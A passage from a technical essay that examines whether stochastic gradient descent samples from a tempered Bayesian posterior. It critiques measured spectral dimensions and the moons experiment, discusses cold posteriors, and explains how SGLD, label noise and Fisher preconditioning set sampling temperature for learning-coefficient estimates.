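where $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull down the loss (not weight decay). With $\gamma = 1$, raising this density to the power $nD_\xi$ gives $e^{-nL}$, the likelihood of the training data. Multiplying by the prior then gives the Bayesian posterior. In the terms used here, the posterior temperature of SGD would be $nD_\xi$, so $\beta = 1/(nD_\xi)$.

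Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the tempering as a result of the posterior counting all the low-loss parameters in a region, while SGD favours those it can reach. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *Almost Bayesian*, is more cautious than the earlier abstract. It limits the claim to "vanilla SGD" and adds "if it exists" after the steady state.

### Measured dimensions

To obtain $d_s$, Hennick and De Baerdemacker estimate $\lambda$ by sampling and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the displacement against the logarithm of time. They trained three language models on the TinyStories dataset for another 1,000 steps, and fine-tuned three image classifiers on Tiny ImageNet, first with Adam and then with 2,000 steps of SGD. The exponent in the table is $d_s/(2\lambda)$, the power of time with which the displacement grows:

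| Model | Exponent | $d_{\text{walk}}$ | $d_s$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 0.33 | 3.0 | 21.4 | 32 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 0.32 | 3.2 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.49 | 2.0 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| ResNet18 | 0.004 | 253 | 0.57 | 72.1 |
| ResNet34 | 0.004 | 237 | 0.62 | 73.5 |
| VGG16 | 0.0004 | 2,281 | 0.14 | 159.7 |

The straight lines fit well, with an $r^2$ of 0.98 for the language models and close to 1 for the image classifiers, so the displacement follows a power law. The fits don't test the Alexander–Orbach relation, because $d_s$ is defined as $2\lambda$ times the fitted slope, which makes the relation hold for any data. By the same definition, the theorem that $d_s \le \lambda$ amounts to a prediction that the slope is at most $\frac{1}{2}$. An independent test of the relation would need to measure the visited volume.

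The exponents for the image classifiers are so small that in the ResNets the displacement grows by only about 3% over 2,000 steps. This is most likely because the displacement includes the distance covered earlier under Adam, which would make almost any slow motion look flat on a logarithmic plot.

The spectral dimension also varies widely between similar runs. In 50 MNIST networks that differed only in their initial weights, $\lambda$ ranged from 18.4 to 23.8 and $d_s$ from −0.3 to 15.5. Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute negative values of $d_s$ to early training, when the estimates of $\lambda$ can be negative. Those estimates are themselves questionable because each came from a single chain of 400 draws without burn-in.

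In MNIST networks trained with large batches and low learning rates, $\lambda$ correlated strongly with the total displacement of the weights. This result does not depend on the definition of $d_s$. Degeneracy and movement thus seem to be related in this regime, whether or not the motion has an effective temperature.

### The moons experiment

To test the link with the posterior, Hennick and De Baerdemacker used "moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. They trained 500 networks on the same 512 points, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128 for 200 epochs. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. They discarded runs that had not converged and approximated the posterior by Langevin sampling. They then sorted the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the SGD solutions with its share of the posterior.

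SGD and the posterior weighted the clusters differently. After tempering with $\xi = 0.5$, the two distributions nearly coincided, with a KL divergence of 0.009, a Wasserstein distance of 0.002 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.003. For two clusters, a KL divergence of 0.009 is about the difference between a 50:50 split and a 57:43 split. The published table gives distances only for the tempered distribution, so it is hard to judge how much tempering improved the match.

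The approximate posterior depended on SGD because the sampler started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest $\lambda$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker justify this choice by saying that the theory concerns the local posterior, which should concentrate around such solutions. But the chain ran for only about 10,000 steps of size $10^{-5}$, a total time of 0.1. For 512 examples, that is at most about half a relaxation time in a direction of curvature 0.01. The starting points could therefore have strongly affected each cluster's share.

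They chose $\xi$ to bring the theoretical SGD distribution close to the observed one, instead of fitting it to the posterior. This is fairer, but the theory relates the SGD distribution to the posterior by an exact formula, so a good fit to one also helps to fit the other. Repeating the experiment at other learning rates and batch sizes with $\xi$ fixed would be a stronger test.

### Does the theory give a temperature?

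A Gibbs steady state requires noise of equal strength in every direction. Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from noise proportional to the Hessian and argue that for large batches and small learning rates, a single number $a$ can replace the matrix $D$. Their lemma shows that the error $\|D - aI\|$ can be made arbitrarily small, but only because $D$ shrinks with $\eta/B$, which leaves the ratio between the noise in steep and flat directions unchanged.

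In the million-parameter network from the section on the shape of the noise, which has curvature 1 in 100 directions and 0.0001 in the rest, approximating $D$ by the best multiple of the identity leaves a relative error of 99.98%. Another lemma in the same appendix shows that $D$ has nearly low rank, and a low-rank matrix is about as far from a multiple of the identity as a matrix can be. The result also assumes large batches, which makes it hard to combine with other derivations. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, for example, derives its tempered posterior for small steps and small batches.

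The scale $\xi$ causes a different problem, because the formula for $D_\xi$ raises this length to a power and has no constant to fix the units. For the ResNet18 in the table, $d_{\text{walk}}$ is about 253, so $\xi = 0.5$ gives a diffusion coefficient of about $10^{75}$ and $\xi = 2$ gives about $10^{-75}$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker reasonably describe the formula as a scaling law instead of an exact relation, but a scaling law with an unknown constant does not determine $\beta$.

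Applying the formula literally to the moons networks confirms this. With $\xi = 0.5$ and $d_{\text{walk}}$ above 2, $D_\xi$ is greater than 1 and the posterior temperature is over 512, whereas the isotropic formula with $\sigma^2 = 1$ gives 0.02. At a loss temperature above 1, a perfect classifier would be less than twice as likely, per unit of volume, as one that guesses at random. SGD is clearly more biased toward low loss than that.

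Hennick and De Baerdemacker remark that the formula gives faster diffusion where $\lambda$ is small. This is true for $\xi > 1$, but at the fitted scale, $\xi = 0.5$, diffusion is faster where $\lambda$ is large.

Even with a correct $D_\xi$, the steady state applies only within a region where $D_\xi$ is constant, and hence where $\lambda$ is nearly constant. The moons experiment compares clusters, whose values of $\lambda$ may differ. Under a true Gibbs distribution at loss temperature $T$, the share of a cluster with minimum loss $L_i$ is roughly proportional to

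$$c_i\,T^{\lambda_i}\,e^{-L_i/T},$$

where $c_i$ measures the size of its low-loss region. If two clusters have the same minimum loss and learning coefficients of 2 and 3, a tenfold rise in temperature makes the second ten times as common relative to the first. Measuring how the shares change with $\eta/B$ would test for a temperature more directly than matching them at one setting.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that a steady state exists. They acknowledge that label noise could keep probability circulating, and they prove that even a small steady drift of the weights rules out a stationary distribution in an unbounded space. They defend the assumption by pointing out that many studies of SGD make it, and that SGD approaches points with small gradients under standard conditions. But a run can approach such a point without having a stationary distribution of any width, as interpolating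 runs do. The weights of their own language models were still moving. Displacement grew as the number of steps to the power 0.33, so doubling the steps increases it by 26%. They also say that the theory is incomplete for adaptive optimizers, which can have several spectral dimensions during one run.

### Which temperature should SGD match?

Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that a Bayesian neural network's posterior at temperature 1 predicts worse than a single network trained with SGD. Lowering the temperature far below 1 improved the predictions considerably, for example for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. This improvement is called the cold posterior effect.

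Wenzel and colleagues temper both the likelihood and the prior. The stationary distribution of SGD with fixed weight decay would have the same form if the noise were isotropic, since both the loss and the decay term are divided by the temperature. Tempering only the likelihood gives a different distribution except at temperature 1, so anyone comparing SGD solutions with posterior samples has to state which version they use.

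The finding is some evidence against the claim that SGD samples from the posterior at temperature 1. Log loss is convex, so averaging the predictions of many samples gives a loss no higher than the samples' average loss. If SGD sampled from that posterior, the full posterior could not have a higher log loss than a typical SGD solution. When its loss is higher, either SGD is not sampling from that posterior or the approximation to the posterior is poor.

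This does not imply that SGD samples from a cold posterior. The best temperature for prediction depends on how well the model describes the data, and *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) argues that the usual priors greatly overestimate the randomness of the labels in clean datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR. In Gaussian process regression, any positive temperature gives an exact posterior under a modified prior. Classification has no such equivalence, but a lower temperature may still express what people believe about clean labels.

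In the one-parameter regression with label noise of variance 0.01, SGD's temperature of 0.195 is lower than the ordinary posterior's but 19.5 times the correct posterior's. Changing the batch size changes SGD's temperature without changing the best temperature.

Later work also disputes how general the effect is. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) obtained near-optimal predictions without cooling, found that cooling can hurt, and attributed the effect largely to data augmentation. Random crops and flips of one image are not independent observations, so it is unclear how strongly they should count in the likelihood. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) cites other explanations involving underfitting, dataset curation and the choice of prior.

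Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, choose the temperature by fitting it to the training labels together with the weights, and their method does about as well as a search over nine temperatures. They also give a formula from singular learning theory for the average test loss of the tempered posterior's predictions at large $n$:

$$L_0 + \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{\lambda - \nu(\beta)}{\beta} + \nu(\beta)\right].$$

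Here $L_0$ is the expected loss at the best parameters and $\nu$ is the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the model's predictions vary under the posterior. For a regular, correct model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are both $d/2$, and the bracket reduces to $d/2$ at every temperature, so test loss does not depend on $\beta$ to this order. In a neural network, $\nu$ depends on $\beta$ in an unknown way, so the formula does not give the best temperature.

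Matching test losses is therefore a weak way to find the temperature of SGD, because a hot and a cold posterior can predict equally well. This may be why Smith and colleagues found the minimum in test loss too flat to locate with 16,384 images. The spread of predictions between independent runs would be more informative, provided that full-batch runs from the same initial weights do not show the same spread.

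## Restoring a temperature by adding noise

Estimating a learning coefficient or averaging predictions over a posterior requires samples at a known temperature. If minibatch noise doesn't produce a known temperature, the direct remedy is to add Gaussian noise of equal variance to every parameter at each SGD step. Welling and Teh introduced this method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*.

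### How much noise to add

Over a time $\eta$, Langevin dynamics at loss temperature $T$ adds noise of variance $2T\eta$. A tempered posterior with inverse temperature $\beta$ has $T = 1/(n\beta)$, so the update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\hat g(\theta_k) + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{n\beta}}\;z_k ,$$

where the entries of $z_k$ are independent standard normal variables. With 50,000 examples and $\beta = 1/\log n$, $n\beta$ is about 4,620. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.0002 per parameter and step.

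Published step sizes and temperatures may need converting to the notation above. Lau and colleagues use a step size $\epsilon$ equal to the variance of the added noise, so the learning rate is $\eta = n\beta\epsilon/2$. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library that takes a loss temperature, for which $1/n$ gives the ordinary posterior and zero gives plain SGD. Setting it to 1, which would be correct for a posterior temperature, makes the sampler 50,000 times too hot on this dataset.

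### Testing whether the added noise dominates

The minibatch noise is still there. In a direction where single-example gradients have variance $c$, it adds $\eta^2c/B$ to the variance of each step. Dividing this by the variance of the added noise gives

$$r = \frac{\eta\,n\beta\,c}{2B} .$$

The two kinds of noise are independent, so near a quadratic minimum the posterior temperature in this direction is $(1+r)/\beta$ at small learning rates. The sampler has the intended temperature only if $r$ is far below 1. With a batch size of 128 and a target of 10.8, which is $\log n$:

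| Learning rate | $c$ | $r$ | Posterior temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0018 | 10.8 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 30.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 30.4 |

Gradient variance usually grows with curvature, so the steep directions exceed the intended temperature first. In an estimate of the learning coefficient, each quadratic direction should contribute $\frac12$ but contributes $(1+r)/2$, or 1.4 when $r$ is 1.8. Sampling the ordinary posterior is harder, because $r$ is 10.8 times larger at $\beta = 1$.

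A small enough learning rate always passes the test because, as *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) explains, the minibatch perturbation is proportional to the step size, while the added noise is proportional to its square root. Welling and Teh therefore shrink the steps during the run, which slows convergence. At the best decay rate, the error of an average over $K$ steps falls as $K^{-1/3}$ instead of the usual $K^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many steps instead of four. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) attributes the slower rate to the shrinking steps, not to the minibatches.

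In practice, most people keep the step size constant. They often make it inversely proportional to $n$ when it multiplies the summed gradient, which corresponds to a fixed $\eta$ here. At $\beta = 1$, the ratio $r$ then grows in proportion to $n$. *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse and Moulines, 2018) proves that for large datasets this version of SGLD departs significantly from the posterior and behaves like SGD.

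There are several ways to lower $r$:

- **Smaller steps.** At $\eta = 0.0001$, a direction of curvature 1 takes about 10,000 steps to relax, and one of curvature 0.01 takes a million steps, or over 2,500 epochs.
- **Larger batches.** These lower $r$ without slowing relaxation, but every step costs more.
- **Control variates.** For each minibatch, the sampler subtracts the gradients of the same examples at a fixed reference point and adds back the full gradient there. Most of the minibatch noise cancels near the reference point. Brosse and Moulines show that the result is about as accurate as Langevin sampling with full gradients.

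One can also add only the noise that the minibatches don't already supply, which has covariance $\frac{2\eta}{n\beta}I - \frac{\eta^2}{B}C$. This requires an estimate of $C$ and works only if $r$ is below 1 in every direction. At the settings in the first row of the table, the limit is $c \approx 550$. Smith and colleagues credit Ahn and colleagues with a 2012 sampler that explicitly accounts for minibatch noise.

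The test is easiest to pass at an interpolating minimum, where SGD without added noise has zero temperature, because $c$ is zero there and so is $r$. The added noise raises the loss, however, which brings back some minibatch noise. If the learning coefficient is 1,000, the loss rises by about 0.22 at $\beta = 1/\log n$, and with squared error $c$ is then roughly 0.4 times the curvature.

### Wandering along null directions

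The loss exerts no force along a null direction, so the added noise produces a random walk whose variance grows by $2\eta/(n\beta)$ per step. At $\eta = 0.0001$, the standard deviation in one such direction is 0.04 after 100 epochs. This is small, but a classifier with a million parameters, ten classes and 50,000 examples has at least 550,000 null directions. If they all stayed null, the walk would carry the parameters a distance of about 30 from their starting point.

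In an unbounded flat valley, the walk settles only if there is a prior. Lau and colleagues want samples only from the neighbourhood of a trained network $\theta^*$, so they use a Gaussian prior centred there:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2\Big).$$

This prior adds a restoring force $\frac{\eta\gamma}{n\beta}(\theta^* - \theta_k)$ to the update, which gives a null direction a stationary variance of $1/\gamma$ for any $\beta$.

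The force also affects directions that are not null. Under this distribution, a direction of curvature $h$ contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{h}{h + \gamma/(n\beta)}$$

to the estimated learning coefficient. With $\gamma = 1$ the contribution drops to half its proper value at a curvature of 0.0002, and with $\gamma = 100$ it does so already at 0.02. Lau and colleagues warn that a large $\gamma$ can overwhelm the gradient and recommend values between 1 and 10 when chains misbehave. If $\gamma$ is too small, the chain may wander to a region of lower loss than its starting point, and the estimate can become negative.

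In practice, the length of the chain may matter more than $\gamma$. For deep linear networks with about 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues used $\epsilon = 2\times10^{-8}$, $\gamma = 1$ and 50,000 steps. The restoring force needs about $2/(\epsilon\gamma) = 10^8$ steps to confine a null direction, so when the chain ends, its standard deviation along that direction is only about 0.03, compared with a stationary value of 1. This does not matter if the valley is straight and its cross-section constant, because the loss is then the same everywhere along it. Near a singular point the cross-section changes, and the estimate depends on how far the chain has moved.

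The estimates in this experiment agreed well with the known learning coefficients. However, the labels contained no noise, so the chains started at an interpolating minimum, where minibatch noise is zero. With noisy labels, the same settings (a million examples and a batch size of 500) would give $r \approx 0.05\,c$, which is too large in any direction where $c$ is above about 10. A simple check is to halve the learning rate at fixed $\beta$. This halves $r$ and should leave the estimate unchanged if the chain is long enough.

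### Moving between minima

Langevin noise sets the temperature within a region long before it balances the probabilities of separate regions. At $\beta = 1/\log n$ the loss temperature is 0.0002, and a barrier of height 0.004 multiplies the mean crossing time by about $10^8$. A localized sampler would therefore very likely stay on one side of such a barrier even without its restoring force.

Duffield and colleagues recommend running many chains in parallel from different starting points, as in an ensemble. In their two-dimensional illustration, a single chain has difficulty moving between modes, while parallel chains cover several. They prove that long runs converge to the posterior. In shorter runs, the share of chains in each mode still depends on the starting points, so these shares reflect the posterior no better than those from ordinary training.

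The theory of such crossings at singular minima is recent and doesn't yet cover ordinary networks. Wang and Zhu note that extending their escape-time formula to an unbounded parameter space would need a confining potential and estimates of how long the process takes to return from far away. The formula gives the mean crossing time, not the chance of a crossing within a given number of steps. It also requires a non-degenerate saddle, but in a network where scaling one layer up and another down leaves the function unchanged, a saddle with nonzero weights in those layers has at least one flat direction and is therefore degenerate.

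### Tests at degenerate minima

General convergence theorems for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that deep linear networks violate this assumption, because with $N$ layers the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$. SGLD with a fixed step size can then diverge. With the loss $\frac12w^4$ and $\eta = 0.0001$, a gradient step overshoots and increases $|w|$ when $|w|$ exceeds 100. The tempered posterior at $\beta = 1/\log n$ has a standard deviation of 0.08, so no chain of practical length would get that far, but the theorems still don't apply.

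Since theory offers no guarantee, Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks, whose local learning coefficients are known exactly. They started each chain at an optimal parameter setting and compared the estimated coefficient with the true one. The most degenerate settings came from networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Settings with varying, usually milder degeneracy came from networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, because finding their exact coefficients takes too much computation in larger networks.

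Plain SGLD was accurate at the milder settings but consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. Too much minibatch noise would have raised the estimates, so slow mixing is a more likely cause. For the loss $\frac12w^4$ at $\beta = 1/\log n$ and $\eta = 0.0001$, relaxation takes at least 325,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for a quadratic loss of curvature 1. Lau and colleagues warn that a chain gives estimates that are too low until it has equilibrated. They advise waiting until the loss trace is flat, since even a slow upward slope can mean a significant underestimate.

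SGLD reached an average error near zero at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its chains diverged at those step sizes. The best sampler combined SGLD with RMSProp, which divides each coordinate's gradient by its recent root-mean-square size, as Adam does. This combined sampler was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, although it overestimated the coefficient at the milder settings. On a small attention-only language model, it gave consistent estimates during training, while plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the combined sampler failed visibly, whereas SGLD could return plausible but wrong values.

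The dominance test suggests one reason for the wider range. If a preconditioner multiplies the gradient in some direction by $S$, the added noise must have variance $2\eta S/(n\beta)$ to keep the same temperature, and $r$ is multiplied by $S$. RMSProp makes $S$ inversely proportional to $\sqrt c$, so $r$ grows only as $\sqrt c$. A thousandfold range of gradient variances then produces a 32-fold range of $r$. (If $S$ varies with position, the update also needs a correction term, which appears in the general equation that Duffield and colleagues give.)

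Deep linear networks don't contain every kind of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the learning coefficients of these networks always equal half the local codimension, which is the number of directions that lead off the set of minima. For the model $w^2x$, half the codimension is $\frac12$, but the learning coefficient is $\frac14$. Why local sampling works as well as it does remains an open problem, and they consider what determines the region a chain explores to be a central question.

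### Label noise

One can also add noise to the labels instead of the parameters, using a fresh random error of variance $s$ for each label at every step. With squared-error loss, this keeps the gradient covariance at $sH$ even at an interpolating minimum. The temperature again varies with direction, as it does in SGD. In the running example, it is $19.5\,sh$ in a direction of curvature $h$.

Label noise reaches the parameters only through the gradient of the network's output, so it adds nothing along null directions and fades at singular points such as $w = 0$ in the model $w^2x$. Isotropic noise does not fade at these points, and in Larsson's limit it pulls the parameters towards the more singular parts of the zero-loss set.

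Random label changes also stop a classifier's margins from growing. If each label in a two-class problem flips with probability $p$ at every step, the average loss on an example has its minimum at a margin of $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, or 2.2 for $p = 0.1$. At that minimum, the gradient with respect to the margin has variance $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 for the same $p$. SGD can therefore have a stationary distribution even on data that the network can separate, but around the minimum of the loss averaged over label flips, not the original loss.

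### Preconditioning with the Fisher matrix

Natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by $F^{-1}$, can give every direction the posterior temperature $n\eta/(2B)$, but $F$ has no inverse if it has null directions. The usual fix is to replace $F$ with $F + \delta I$ for a small damping constant $\delta$, as Smith and colleagues did for their networks.

Damping brings the unequal temperatures back. In a direction where $F$ and $C$ both equal $h$, each step shrinks the displacement by a fraction $\eta h/(h+\delta)$ and adds noise of variance $\eta^2h/(B(h+\delta)^2)$. For small steps the stationary variance is therefore $\eta/(2B(h+\delta))$, and comparing it with the posterior gives

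$$\text{posterior temperature} = \frac{n\eta}{2B}\cdot\frac{h}{h+\delta} .$$

Well above $\delta$ this is the intended value. Well below it, the method behaves like SGD with learning rate $\eta/\delta$. The next table uses $\eta = 0.1$ for label noise and the damped Fisher matrix, and $\eta = 0.0001$ with $\beta = 1/\log n$ for SGLD:

| Curvature | Label noise, $s = 1$ | Damped Fisher, $\delta = 0.1$ | SGLD |
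|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 | 17.8 | 10.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.195 | 1.78 | 10.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00195 | 0.0195 | 10.8 |
| 0 | no noise | no noise | 10.8, if there is a prior |

Lowering $\delta$ extends the range over which temperatures are equal, but the effective learning rate can then be as large as $\eta/\delta$ in flat directions, where small errors in the estimate of $F$ are most harmful. Preconditioning only rescales existing noise, so it cannot create noise in a null direction for any value of $\delta$, and it does not help at an interpolating minimum, where $C$ is zero.

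Smith and colleagues also propose a corrected update for regions where $F$ varies, which multiplies the stationary density by $\sqrt{\det F}$. This factor is the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that doesn't depend on how the model is parameterized. In the model $w^kx$ it is proportional to $|w|^{k-1}$, so for $k \ge 2$ it vanishes at the singular point. It also raises the learning coefficient there to $\frac12$ for every $k$, so the posterior no longer favors more degenerate solutions. Smith and colleagues give another version with a uniform prior, which still favors them, but both versions require a positive definite matrix. Langevin noise with a Gaussian prior does not, because it never inverts $F$.
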